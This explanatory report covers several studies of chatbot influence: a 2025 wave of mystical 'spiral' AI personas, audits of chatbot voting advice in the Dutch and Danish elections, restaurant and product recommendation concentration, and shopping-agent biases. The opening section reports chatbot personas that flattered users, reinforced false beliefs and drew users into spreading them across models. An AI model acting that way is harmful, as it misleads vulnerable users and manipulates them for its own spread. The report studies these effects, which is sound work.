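Users certainly copied from one another. In the few full transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with someone else's prompt, which was supposed to awaken the AI. She tried several of these prompts on GPT-5, and about half produced a similar persona. Users also shared longer files describing a particular persona so that it could continue in a new chat or on another company's model.

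One of her readers, who had been through a months-long episode, reported that a short text of this kind recreated the same persona in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, dropped the persona. This is one person's recollection, but it shows how a persona that began in one chatbot could reach users of another.

Other evidence suggests that many people reached the themes independently. Some users were upset to find what they thought were their own discoveries in other people's posts, and accused the posters of copying or stealing. Many of the forums had about ten subscribers and only one person posting. Users wrote mainly about their own AI and took little interest in anyone else's, which would be unexpected in a fad. But Lopez found it hard to tell how much people had copied, and someone can read a post, forget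 it and later use its vocabulary in a chat.

The posts of 2025 probably don't explain Claude's spirals because, as one reader argued, Anthropic had most likely finished collecting the training text for the Claude 4 models before the wave of posts began. But those models could still have learned the themes from older writing. Another reader had recorded similar motifs, including recursion and being inside a dream, in language models in 2023 and 2024. People had also been publishing strange conversations between chatbots for some time, and many science fiction stories are about machines becoming conscious. Two models can arrive at the same theme independently because both learned it from the same books and websites.

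### People who were already interested

The people involved may also have selected themselves. The strongest predictors Lopez noticed were use of psychedelics or heavy use of cannabis, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism or pseudoscience. She didn't compare these people with other Reddit users or with ChatGPT users in general, so the list is only her impression. She also came across grandmothers, teenagers, successful developers and people who had once sneered at AI enthusiasts.

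Self-selection probably partly explains who was affected, but it explains the timing less well, because many people were interested in mysticism before April 2025 and GPT-4o had been available since May 2024.

The timing suggests that the model is the more likely cause. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March, just before the rise. Lopez considered this a more likely cause than the 28 April update, which many people had blamed for making the model flatter its users, because cases were already rising rapidly by then. On 10 April, ChatGPT began remembering past chats, which could have let a persona develop across conversations. That also came slightly too late to have started the rise, unless OpenAI had been testing it earlier. The decline in August coincided with OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o on the 7th, although the company brought it back within days.

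These dates make it likely that changes to the model played a large part, but they don't rule out copying. An update might have made existing prompts work better and so led people to share them more. Lopez's dates also come from public posts, and some of the conversations behind those posts must have started earlier.

### The dispute over the word "parasitic"

Lopez called a persona parasitic when it harmed its user and also got the user to help it spread. She used "harm" broadly, to include reinforcing false beliefs. Like a tapeworm, a persona can be parasitic in this sense without having intentions.

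The main objection came from nostalgebraist, a blogger who writes about language models, who argued that the article described the texts at length but said little about what the people believed. If they thought a conscious being was in trouble, nostalgebraist argued, then posting on its behalf was voluntary altruism, even if misguided. Nostalgebraist compared the article to a description of Christianity as an unusual kind of text that infects people and makes them construct large buildings, without mentioning what Christians believe.

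Another reader liked this feature of the article and argued that the versions of the AI that spread best will be the ones that claim to be conscious, whether or not they are. Nostalgebraist replied that this already relies on a theory of human psychology, because people spread such claims when they find them believable or moving. Nobody could predict which texts will spread without some account of why people pass on this one and ignore most others.

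Lopez answered that a host's consent or good motives don't make a parasite harmless, since an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might feel wonderful. She had left out individual users' beliefs partly to protect the users from hostile attention. When another reader challenged her claim that most cases were clearly parasitic, she agreed she might have overstated it, and she edited the article. She also said the term did not apply to people who merely believed their AI was conscious and their friend.

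Nostalgebraist makes the stronger argument about prediction, and Lopez is right that good intentions don't rule out harm. But the word "parasitic" implies both harm and spread. Researchers need to measure these separately, because a persona might harm someone who never posts about it, and harmless ideas can spread widely.

One reader compared the personas to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion passes on very little information, because the other protein could already fold that way. Similarly, a shared prompt might only trigger a tendency the model already has. If so, a prompt could spread from person to person while most of the themes came from the model.

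### Telling drift from spread

The two explanations predict different results in tests that researchers could run:

| Test | If the model supplies the themes | If people pass them on |
|---|---|---|
| Long chats on new accounts, with a user who never mentions AI or mysticism | The themes still appear | The themes rarely appear |
| Users who have never seen the posts or prompts | About as many cases as among similar users who have | Few cases |
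| The company changes or withdraws the model | The number of new cases changes quickly | New cases continue on other models |
| Unusual details in a persona | The same details follow many different prompts | The details match the prompt that the user pasted, including its mistakes |

The first test would be the most informative, and it needs no human volunteers. Researchers could simulate three kinds of user: one who discusses ordinary subjects, one who hints that the chatbot might be conscious, and one who pastes in a shared prompt. Each would hold several hundred long conversations with the same model. If the themes appeared often even with the first, that would be drift. If they appeared much more often with the second, that would support Mills. If they appeared only with the third, copying would be the better explanation. To apply the results to 2025, the researchers would need the versions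 of GPT-4o from before and after the 27 March update, which OpenAI could supply.

A trial with real people would be harder to justify. Lopez was inclined to think it acceptable if participants received a clear warning first, but she expected the warning to deter or protect most susceptible people.

Complete chat histories would help explain the original cases by showing whether the user or the model mentioned spirals first, and whether the user had pasted in someone else's text. Researchers would also have to ask users what they had read elsewhere. OpenAI could also count how many of the longest ChatGPT conversations from spring 2025 reached these themes, using classifiers like those in its study of ChatGPT use. That count would include conversations by people who never posted about them.

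## Voting advice in the 2025 Dutch election

Researchers can check a chatbot's voting advice by inventing a voter who agrees with one party on nearly everything and seeing whether the chatbot names that party. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), which also coordinates the oversight of algorithms in the Netherlands, tested four chatbots this way. It published the results on 21 October 2025, eight days before the general election.

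### Fifteen parties and two voting aids

Dutch voters have many parties to choose from. The country is a single constituency in which parties win seats in proportion to their votes (International IDEA, *Parliamentary Elections, 29 October 2025*). Going into the election, 15 parties held seats in the 150-member parliament (Reuters, *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election*, 2025).

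Voters can narrow down the list of parties with an online voting aid, such as StemWijzer or Kieskompas. Users answer about 30 questions, and the site works out which party agrees with them most (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, *Fact check*, Euronews, 2025). The sites don't use a language model. They take each party's positions from sources such as its manifesto, and anyone can check their method.

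### How the authority tested the chatbots

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens used statements from the two voting aids to create fictitious voters, each with views that fitted a particular party (*Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, 2026). It gave these profiles to the chatbots and asked for the three most suitable parties. It then compared the advice with the party each profile was designed to fit.

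The chatbots were ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Le Chat. Press accounts differ on the number of profiles. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien give 200 for each party in parliament, which would be 3,000 for 15 parties, while Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives 1,500 in total. Both numbers are too large for chance to explain the main results.

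This design is strong because each question has a known answer. If a voter shares the views of the CDA, the Christian Democratic party, a good adviser should mention that party. When a coding assistant picks Stripe, by contrast, it's hard to prove that another payment service would have suited the project better.

The profiles were also more clear-cut than real voters, who may agree with one party about housing and another about immigration, and may type two sentences instead of answering 30 questions. The audit therefore shows how chatbots handled clear cases, and real requests could produce a different mix of recommendations. The voting aids also had an advantage because the profiles came from their own statements.

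### Two parties in first place

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that in more than 56% of cases, the four chatbots' first choice was either the PVV (Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom) or GroenLinks-PvdA (an alliance of the Greens and Labour). For one chatbot, which the announcement did not name, the figure was above 80%.

D66 (centrist liberals), the VVD (right-leaning liberals), the Socialist Party and the Party for the Animals came first much less often. The CDA, the farmers' party BBB, the Protestant SGP and DENK almost never came first, even when a profile exactly matched their views.

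If each of the 15 parties had the same number of profiles, advice that always matched the profile would have put the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in 2 cases out of 15, or about 13%. The gap between 13% and 56% measures how badly the chatbots did on this test. The share of real users who would have been given one of these two parties could differ from 56%, because far more Dutch people vote for the PVV than for the SGP.

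These percentages count only first-place recommendations. A voter who asked for three parties might have found a better match in second or third place, and nobody knows how many voters read that far before deciding.

### The vacuum cleaner effect

The authority calls the pattern a "stofzuigereffect", or vacuum cleaner effect. The chatbots recommended GroenLinks-PvdA to most left-wing progressive profiles and the PVV to most right-wing conservative ones, and they almost never recommended centrist parties. The advice reflected voters' views, but mainly whether they leaned left or right.

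To illustrate the effect on variety, suppose a country has six parties, three on the left and three on the right, and each is the best match for 100 voters.

| Type of advice | Recommendations for the six parties, from left to right | Effective number of parties |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best match | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 6 |
| One party for each side | 300, 0, 0, 0, 0, 300 | 2 |
| The same party for everyone | 600, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

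In the second row, the chatbot never recommends four of the parties, yet it sends every voter to a party on their own side. Most of these voters would probably find the advice plausible. Someone who tested the chatbot with a left-wing profile and then a right-wing one would see the answer change and might conclude that it was tailoring its advice closely to each voter.

The same calculation can be applied to the audit's results. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the PVV took 30% of first places and GroenLinks-PvdA 25%. Even if the 13 other parties in parliament had shared the rest equally, the effective number of parties would have been about 6, compared with 15 if the profiles had been divided equally among the parties and each had been matched correctly. For the chatbot that named one of the two leading parties in over 80%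 of cases, the number would have been at most about 3.

A test for political bias could easily miss this distortion, because the chatbots gave 30% of first places to the far right and 25% to the left, which looks fairly balanced. Within each side, though, voters who disagree about farming, religion or animal welfare get the same answer.

### Why these two parties

The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025) reports that the authority attributed the bias to how chatbots work and did not consider it deliberate. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that it isn't surprising if a language model picks a party that seems a "safe choice" for one end of the spectrum. He added that models can fail to distinguish between parties that agree on most issues.

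Popularity probably explains some of this, since forecasts had these two parties winning the most seats. But it can't explain all of it, because the chatbots also named JA21, a fairly young right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often. They almost never put the CDA first, even though it was closing in on the PVV in the polls. The models may have learned which parties were prominent at an earlier time, when the CDA was weaker, but that wouldn't explain why they named JA21 so often.

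A better test would give the chatbots the same profiles along with the parties' manifestos, with the party names removed. If the advice then matched the profiles, the earlier mismatch would come from what the models associate with the names. If it still didn't match, the models would be failing to compare the profiles with the manifestos correctly.

### Who would ask a chatbot

Any effect on the election depends first on how many people asked chatbots for advice. *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) reports a survey of 1,220 people, conducted before the vote by AlgoSoc, a group of researchers at five Dutch universities. Of those surveyed, 10% said they were likely to ask ChatGPT or a similar tool for advice about candidates, parties or election issues, 13% said they might, and 77% thought it unlikely.

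| Age | Likely | Maybe | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 17.2% | 18.6% | 64.2% |
| 35–54 | 8.4% | 15.9% | 75.7% |
| 55 and over | 5.9% | 9.9% | 84.2% |

AlgoSoc extrapolates this to roughly 1.8 million people, which seems too high because it is a tenth of the Dutch population, including children. A tenth of the about 13.6 million registered voters would be 1.36 million, and only 78.3% of registered voters voted.

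The survey also measured intentions, so some people who said they were likely to ask will have forgotten or changed their minds, and others may have asked without planning to. AlgoSoc suspects that people underreport a habit they think others disapprove of, which would make the true number higher. The question was also broad enough to count someone who wants a chatbot to explain a housing policy but would never ask it to choose a party.

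In his letter to parliament, *Verzamelbrief verkiezingen*, interior minister Heerma (2026) wrote, without giving figures, that more and more voters had used chatbots before the October election, either as a voting aid or for information about the process.

### The result of the election

D66 came first with 16.9% of the vote, narrowly ahead of the PVV. The chatbots had seldom put D66 first. Both parties they favoured lost seats, while the CDA gained seats.

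The election result can't show whether the chatbots' advice had an effect. D66 won, but it might have won by more if no one had consulted a chatbot. Even an easy PVV win wouldn't have proved an effect, because the most likely reason for it would have been that the party was already leading the polls.

A rough calculation suggests how large an effect might have been. Suppose 5% of voters, about half the share who told AlgoSoc they were likely to ask a chatbot, did so and voted for its first choice. Suppose also that the PVV got 30% of those recommendations, as in the audit, and would have had 17% of the vote without them. Its share would then rise by 0.05 × (30 − 17), or 0.65 percentage points, which is about one seat in the 150-seat parliament.

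Nobody could detect a change of 0.65 points from the final result, since campaigns, debates and scandals often move parties by much more. But the change would be larger than the gap between the PVV and D66, which International IDEA puts at a tenth of a point, so voting advice could in principle decide which party comes first.

The 5% is a guess and may well be too high. The effect would also be smaller if many of the right-wing users whom a chatbot advised to vote for the PVV already planned to.

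### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

Experiments can provide the comparison group that an election lacks. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate shifted by around 10 points.

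This is strong evidence that a conversation with a chatbot can change how people intend to vote. But the researchers had told these chatbots to persuade. ChatGPT has no such instruction when someone asks which party matches their views, and it may mention the party in only a single sentence.

But ordinary advice doesn't necessarily have a smaller effect. The participants in the experiments hadn't asked anyone how to vote, while people who request a recommendation are often undecided and may be more willing to follow it. AlgoSoc notes that many people use StemWijzer or Kieskompas only days before an election, and expects the same of chatbots. An experiment suited to the Dutch case would randomly assign undecided voters to a chatbot that hasn't been told to persuade them, a voting aid or neither, and ask them afterwards how they voted.

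### Denmark and the Dutch municipal elections

Researchers in Copenhagen ran a similar audit (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). They based their fictitious voters on real candidates' answers to a questionnaire that the news outlet Altinget published for Denmark's 2022 general election. The chatbots' recommendations were again very uneven, and three parties stood out: the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right.

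This looks like the Dutch pattern with an extra party in the middle, though the party names alone don't show which voters the chatbots directed to each one. It suggests that chatbots don't always leave out centrist parties. They may recommend whichever party they associate most strongly with each part of the political spectrum.

The Danish researchers also had the chatbots answer the questionnaire themselves. All of them came out at the centre or left of it, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, neither of which is among the three parties that stood out in the recommendations. A chatbot's apparent politics is therefore a poor predictor of its voting advice, much as models' rankings of programming languages were of the ones they used.

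The Dutch authority tested chatbots again before the municipal elections of March 2026. It warned that they ignored local parties, according to a headline on NL Times' *voting aid* page. Local parties run in only one municipality, so models presumably have much less text about them to learn from. If so, chatbots could steer voters in many towns toward the same national parties.

Some people had built voting aids on language models, including keus.nl, which used Claude. Bikker and Heerma (2026) discussed such sites in *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken*, a written exchange between an MP and the minister, after local media reported that they were misleading voters in Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen. Some of the sites' advice named parties that did not exist. The creator of keus.nl took it offline.

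### What developers and officials have done

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants developers to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice. Van der Burgt compared requests for such advice to questions about making improvised weapons, which chatbots refuse to answer. Developers had said they were taking measures to prevent voting advice, but the authority found that these often did not work.

The audit led Heerma's ministry to speak with Anthropic and OpenAI about their responsibilities during elections. When he reported this in March 2026, he did not say what the companies had replied or promised. He also told parliament that no Dutch body had the power to act against unreliable AI voting aids. The government had always stayed out of voting aids to remain neutral, and he was considering whether that should change.

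If chatbots refused to give voting advice, they would no longer steer many voters toward the same parties, but some voters would lose help they value. Jianlong Zhu, a doctoral researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that people who don't understand a statement in a voting aid often click an answer at random, and that a chatbot can explain the terms. In his research, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using the chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards. He thinks voters should ask chatbots about parties, not for a recommendation.

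In Germany, Michel Schimpf and colleagues launched Wahl.Chat before the February 2025 election. It uses party manifestos to answer questions about where parties stand, and tells users when a manifesto doesn't cover the subject. At Tilburg University, Naomi Kamoen has helped develop a chatbot that explains the statements and difficult terms in a voting aid, using answers that researchers wrote. Users who ask this chatbot what a term means may all get the same explanation, but they can still disagree about the statement and end up with different parties.

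## Restaurant and product recommendations

A chatbot could name all 15 parties in the Dutch parliament in one answer, but a city has far more restaurants than any answer can list. Each recommendation therefore leaves out nearly all of them, and variety depends on whether the places left out of one person's answer appear in someone else's.

Chen and colleagues tested this in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. They asked five models for restaurant recommendations on behalf of 320 invented people, covering every combination of five income bands, eight age groups, two sexes and four kinds of residence (from local resident to tourist). Each model answered twice for every person in every neighbourhood, once with an open question and once with a fixed list to choose from, for a total of nearly a million requests.

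### Restaurants that no profile gets

The open question gave the neighbourhood's name and coordinates and asked for ten restaurants within 5 km. The researchers then looked up each suggested restaurant in a database of real venues. Their invisibility rate, the share of real venues in an area that a model named for none of the 320 profiles, averaged 94.2%.

Part of that figure comes from the limited number of recommendations, since ten names for each of 320 profiles can cover at most 3,200 venues. A model that picked at random would miss about 73% of the venues in an area with 10,000, but 4% in an area with 1,000. Names that didn't belong to a real restaurant also used up some of the recommendations. About 31% of the different names matched nothing in the database, and this was more common in neighbourhoods with fewer visitors and fewer Yelp reviews.

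The fixed list removes both problems. For each neighbourhood, the researchers drew 100 real venues at random and told the model to choose ten. Invented names almost disappeared, but on average the model still never chose 41.5% of the venues for any profile.

If a model chose ten of the 100 venues at random each time, a given venue would have a 90% chance of being left out of any one answer. Its chance of being left out of all 320 would be 0.9³²⁰, or about 2 in a quadrillion. Random choice would therefore almost certainly have included every venue in every neighbourhood.

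Some omissions may be reasonable, since the lists included coffee shops and fast-food outlets that a sensible adviser might skip. The profiles also differed only in demographics. Specific requests, such as for ramen, a cheap breakfast or a table for twelve, would probably bring up some of the missing venues. The researchers set the randomness to zero, so each profile got a single answer. They don't mention shuffling the list between requests, so some venues may have been left out because of their position in it. The 41.5% figure does show that a large part of the list is never recommended when only the description of the person changes, even across 320 variations.

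Of the features tested, the number of Yelp reviews best predicted whether a model would pick a venue, with an effect about fourteen times that of the venue's Yelp rating. This looks like popularity bias, since the models' choices depended on how much people had written about a place and hardly at all on how much they liked it. But all the features together explained only a small part of the models' choices.

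### Gaps that models share

Switching to another chatbot would often not help a user find the missing restaurants. All five models left out the same 18.8% of the listed venues, compared with an expected 2.0% if each had overlooked venues independently. All five named 24.2%, compared with an expected 4.3% under the same assumption. Some agreement beyond chance is unsurprising, because five good advisers would also leave out some of the same places. Still, users of any of these models would miss the restaurants in that 18.8%, whether or not those restaurants deserved to be left out.

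Newer models did somewhat better on the open question:

| Model | Real venues never named | Names with no match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.7% | 35.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.1% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.4% | 23.5% |

More than 90% of venues were still missing. The change is larger when measured by the share of venues that did appear, which rose from 2.3% to 8.9% between the two OpenAI models and from 4.7% to 9.6% between Google's.

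Web search did not widen GPT-6 Luna's coverage of restaurants. With search, its invisibility rate did not fall significantly in any of the five cities, and it rose in three. Searching may lead the model to the same few articles about the best places to eat, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

A study in Bali found a similar pattern using assistants that could all search the web. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, counted 4,776 restaurants, cafés and bars in Canggu and Ubud, two areas popular with tourists. He then sent ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 96 realistic requests, such as one from a remote worker looking for a quiet café with good wifi, and repeated them over a week. The assistants made 9,791 recommendations but never recommended 85.6% of the venues. If each recommendation had gone to a random venue, only about 13% would have been left out. Even among venues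 with at least fifty ratings, 72.6% were never recommended.

These requests described occasions and tastes as well as demographics, which addresses one of the doubts about the American figures. Venues with more reviews were again more likely to appear, as were those with their own website, listed prices and more mentions on other sites. A higher star rating made no detectable difference.

Norly, which funded the study, sells hospitality businesses tools for managing reviews and becoming more visible to AI, so it benefits if restaurant owners worry about being invisible. Pitenin published his plan before the main data collection, and some of his results don't help Norly's business. For instance, a Foursquare listing had no positive effect, though people in the trade often assume it helps.

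When he checked the names, about a fifth of those in Bali had no match at first, but many were nicknames or old names of real places, and only one looked invented. Chen and colleagues counted any name without a close match as fabricated, so the 31% in the American study may include some real restaurants. The assistants he tested did recommend permanently closed venues 93 times.

### Income, age and residence

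The models chose different restaurants depending on the stated profile. From the same 100 venues, they recommended places to people with household incomes above $200,000 where the typical bill was 117% higher, and visits 37% lower, than at those recommended to people with incomes under $25,000. Tourists got more expensive and less-visited restaurants, farther from the neighbourhood's centre, than locals with the same income. People under 18 got cheap, busy places, averaging about 1,095 visits compared with 621 for adults. Differences between men and women were smaller.

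This makes recommendations differ between groups but not within them. In this test, two tourists of the same age, sex and income would have got the same ten names, even if their tastes were very different.

Some of the differences could be appropriate, since richer people can afford more. To separate what people can afford from the tastes the model associates with them, the researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o-mini and gave every profile the same budget. The budget was $35 to $45 per person depending on the city, enough for roughly four-fifths of the venues. Eight of the 13 statistically significant differences remained, which suggests that affordability was not the whole explanation. The highest-income profiles still got restaurants costing $13.30 more per transaction than the lowest-income profiles did.

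Chen and colleagues call the remaining difference in recommendations bias. The test shows that the model inferred users' tastes, but not that the inference was wrong, because richer people may on average prefer pricier restaurants even on the same budget. The inference is hardest to defend for an individual. A student with $45 for a birthday dinner would tend to get a cheaper recommendation than a banker with the same $45, even though neither has said what they like to eat.

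### Where the money would go

To estimate what this advice could do to restaurants, Chen and colleagues ran a simulation. They took visit counts from mobile phone data and supposed that 10% of dining decisions in each neighbourhood followed the models instead. As with the budgeting programs, the change in a venue's share of visits is then 0.1 × (recommendation share − current share). Multiplying the change in visits by each venue's typical bill gives the change in revenue:

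| Type of venue | Average change per location per year |
|---|---|
| Seafood restaurants | +$23,840 |
| Bars | +$20,576 |
| Independent restaurants | +$14,326 |
| Cafés | −$3,913 |
| Fast-food outlets | −$13,525 |
| Chick-fil-A | −$35,767 |
| McDonald's | −$42,354 |

The biggest sellers lose the most customers when people follow the models' recommendations. McDonald's, for example, gets a large share of real visits but a much smaller share of the recommendations. A model can therefore move spending from dominant chains to small businesses even if it never recommends a large part of the market.

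Those small businesses wouldn't share the gain evenly. In the formula, a venue with no recommendations loses a tenth of its visits, whoever owns it. Suppose an area has 100,000 restaurant visits a year, and two noodle shops get 500 each. If the models give one shop 4% of their recommendations and never recommend the other, the first gains 350 visits and the second loses 50. Visits would then be spread more evenly across brands, because fewer diners eat at McDonald's, but less evenly between the noodle shops.

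The 10% is an assumption, and the researchers also ran the simulation at 5% and 20%. Ten percent seems high for now. Even if the 42% of American adults who search with chatbots all consulted one before every meal out, they would have to follow its recommendation about a quarter of the time to reach 10%, and people often go back to places they already know. For comparison, Pitenin cites a study by Iannelli and Ai that linked people's conversations with an assistant to their web browsing. Among people who had shown no earlier interest in a brand, a recommendation raised searches for it by 4.3 percentage points and visits to its website by 2.4, though these figures don't count purchases.

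Other assumptions probably matter more. The simulation gives all 320 profiles equal weight, so a quarter of its diners are tourists and an eighth are under 18. Like the budgeting example, it also assumes that followers would otherwise have chosen like everyone else. But someone who wants a quick burger on the way to work has little reason to ask for advice. If most of the people who ask were going to a sit-down restaurant anyway, McDonald's would lose far less than $42,354 per location, and the recommended restaurants would take business mainly from other sit-down restaurants. The simulation also assumes that everyone pays the usual price at the new venue, though a person who had planned to buy a burger may not be willing to pay for a seafood dinner. The dollar amounts therefore deserve little weight, but the finding that models recommend big chains less often than people visit them is firmer.

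### Different lists from the same pool

Chatbots normally use some randomness, so their lists of brands vary a great deal. Rand Fishkin of SparkToro, which makes audience-research software for marketers, tested this with Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers. According to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*, 600 volunteers put 12 fixed prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reported that ChatGPT and Google's AI each repeated a list less than 1% of the time, and repeated it in the same order less than 0.1% of the time.

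Gumshoe's business depends on brand mentions being steady enough to measure. In SparkToro's *Office Hours* (2026), a recorded presentation of the results, Fishkin said he had expected them not to be and suspected marketers were wasting their money. He came to think that a brand's rank in a list means nothing, but that the share of answers mentioning the brand is a reasonable measure. The second conclusion serves Gumshoe's interests, but the raw counts support it.

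In those counts, each prompt's three most-mentioned brands appeared, on average, in 64% of ChatGPT's answers, 73% of Claude's and 68% of Google's. ChatGPT named one cancer hospital, City of Hope, in 69 of 71 answers. The variety of recommendations depended on the subject: the AI tools named more than 200 science fiction novels, but only nine of the eleven places to buy a Volvo around Los Angeles.

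A model can almost never repeat a list exactly, even though the same leading names appear most of the time. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model draws on 20 headphone brands out of the hundreds on sale. Four of them each have a 70% chance of appearing in an answer, and the other 16 each have about a 14% chance, so the average list has five brands. Two lists are identical only if they include and leave out the same brands among the 20. If each brand's appearance is independent of the others, the chance of that is about 0.15%, or 1 in 670. Yet nearly everyone sees at least one of the four leaders, and no one sees a brand outside the 20.

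Rewording the question doesn't prevent this either, as users still tend to get the same brands. SparkToro asked people how they would request headphones for a relative who travels, and got 142 prompts with hardly any wording in common. Gumshoe ran them all through seven families of models. Communicate reports that four brands each appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 responses. The shared need apparently affected the recommendations more than the wording did. Design is a field with many thousands of firms, and when people asked for a design agency for a coffee shop, even the leading names appeared much less often.

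The Bali study also found that the lists changed but drew on a limited pool of venues. Pitenin compared two lists by dividing the number of venues they shared by the total number of distinct venues across them. Two lists of five with two venues in common score 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. When he repeated an identical request, the average score ranged from 0.22 for Claude to 0.45 for Gemini, and rewording the request lowered it further. Answers collected two weeks later differed from the originals no more than answers from the same week differed from one another. The lists seem to be random draws from a largely stable pool of venues.

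Pitenin also found that, among the venues included in an answer, those with higher ratings and more reviews were more likely to come first. This suggests that the order has some meaning, contrary to Fishkin's claim. The effects were modest, so a single list is still weak evidence of which option the model favours.

Different companies' assistants draw on overlapping pools of names but favour different ones. In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude 215 shopping prompts and scored the overlap in the same way. The overlap was 0.35 between the two assistants, compared with 0.50 to 0.61 when they ran the same prompt again on one assistant. This is consistent with the shared gaps that Chen and colleagues found, because models can leave out the same things and still pick different ones from the rest.

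Random variation in the lists spreads users among the venues in the pool, but it doesn't help venues outside it. In Bali, the most-recommended café got only 1.9% of the recommendations, so visitors who followed the advice wouldn't all have gone to the same place. But 25 venues, about one in every 190, together got 28.5%.

### What shopping agents buy

An agent that places the order itself buys one product instead of giving the user a list to choose from. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to see what agents choose. Each page showed eight real Amazon listings for one kind of product, such as staplers or toothpaste, in two rows of four. The agent had to buy the one that would suit a typical person. The researchers shuffled the positions between trials and tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now old models.

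In some categories, purchases were concentrated on certain products, and the agents never bought two of the eight staplers. The favourite also depended on the model. Claude bought one Fitbit fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two models bought it about 25% of the time. As with coding agents, a mix of models would therefore spread purchases out. Agents that knew their owners' tastes might also make more varied choices, since these agents were shopping only for a "typical person".

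A product's position on the page strongly affected whether the agents bought it. The researchers' estimates imply that if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would still buy the one in the top left corner about 37% of the time, which would cut the effective number of options from 8 to about 4.8. Claude preferred the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Showing every agent the same page concentrates the benefit on one seller, but the shop can average out the advantage by shuffling the products each time.

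A badge stays with its product wherever the product appears. For a product that an agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time, the researchers found that an "Overall Pick" badge raised that rate to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude and 43% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%. Measured by price, the "Overall Pick" badge would let a seller charge 65% more without losing sales with GPT-4.1, 92% more with Claude and 138% more with Gemini. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) applies the same measure to sellers' marketing cues and finds that models respond to them in partly similar ways, so a cue that works on one company's agent may also draw in shoppers who use another's.

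People also favour top positions and recommended products, and Allouah and colleagues had no human shoppers for comparison, so they can't tell whether agents concentrate purchases more than people do. Their experiment does show that what agents buy can change for reasons unrelated to the products. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and sales shifted between products that hadn't changed.

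Sellers can cause shifts too. The researchers had another model rewrite one product's description in each category without inventing features. In three-quarters of the tests this had no significant effect, but it raised one iPhone cover's share of Gemini's purchases by 23.6 percentage points. Each test changed only one seller's description, and the gain might shrink if all eight sellers rewrote theirs.

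## Films, books and pages chosen by an assistant

An assistant may have information about its user's tastes, which the agents in the mock online shop did not. *The Basic B\*\*\* Effect* (Matz, Horton and Goethals, 2025) compared agents that had a profile of the user with agents that had none. It measured how mainstream and how varied the agents' choices were.

### Two pages that the user already liked

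Their first study uses data that a Facebook application gathered between 2007 and 2012. It covers 1,000 American users who had each followed at least 110 pages, on subjects as varied as Taylor Swift and gummy worms. The researchers drew 100 pages at random from each user's list and arranged them in 50 pairs, and GPT-4o chose one page from each pair. The generic agent's prompt contained only the question of which page to follow next. The personalised agent also received the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line description that the model had written from their status updates.

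Since the users followed both pages in every pair, there is no record of which one they would have preferred. Matz and colleagues therefore compared the agent's picks with a random pick from each pair. A random half of someone's pages is, on average, as popular and as varied as the whole, so any consistent difference between the agent's picks and the random ones comes from the agent. The design also rules out that the agent simply picked pages the user disliked.

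The baseline was a random pick, so Columbia Business School, where the researchers work, overstates it by describing it as participants' "unaided choices". Someone who had to choose between the two pages might also have taken the better-known one.

The researchers scored distinctiveness by counting how many users in the data followed each page (12,353 for Eminem, 69 for Edith Piaf) and taking the median count for the chosen pages. A lower median means a more distinctive set. Distinctiveness usually means how far one person's choices differ from other people's. This measure is narrower, because two users with the same ten obscure pages would both count as highly distinctive.

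They measured range by how evenly the pages were spread over topics such as music and sport, and by how much the pages differed in the average personality of their followers.

| Change from a random pick (*d*) | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Range of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Range of followers' personalities | +0.12 | −0.09 |

The figures are values of Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.21 means that a set of pages chosen by the generic agent is more mainstream than a random set about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the agent had no effect. For the personalised agent, with a *d* of 0.08, the share is about 52%. The largest effect, 0.31, means that the personalised agent's set covers a narrower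 range of topics than a random set about 59% of the time.

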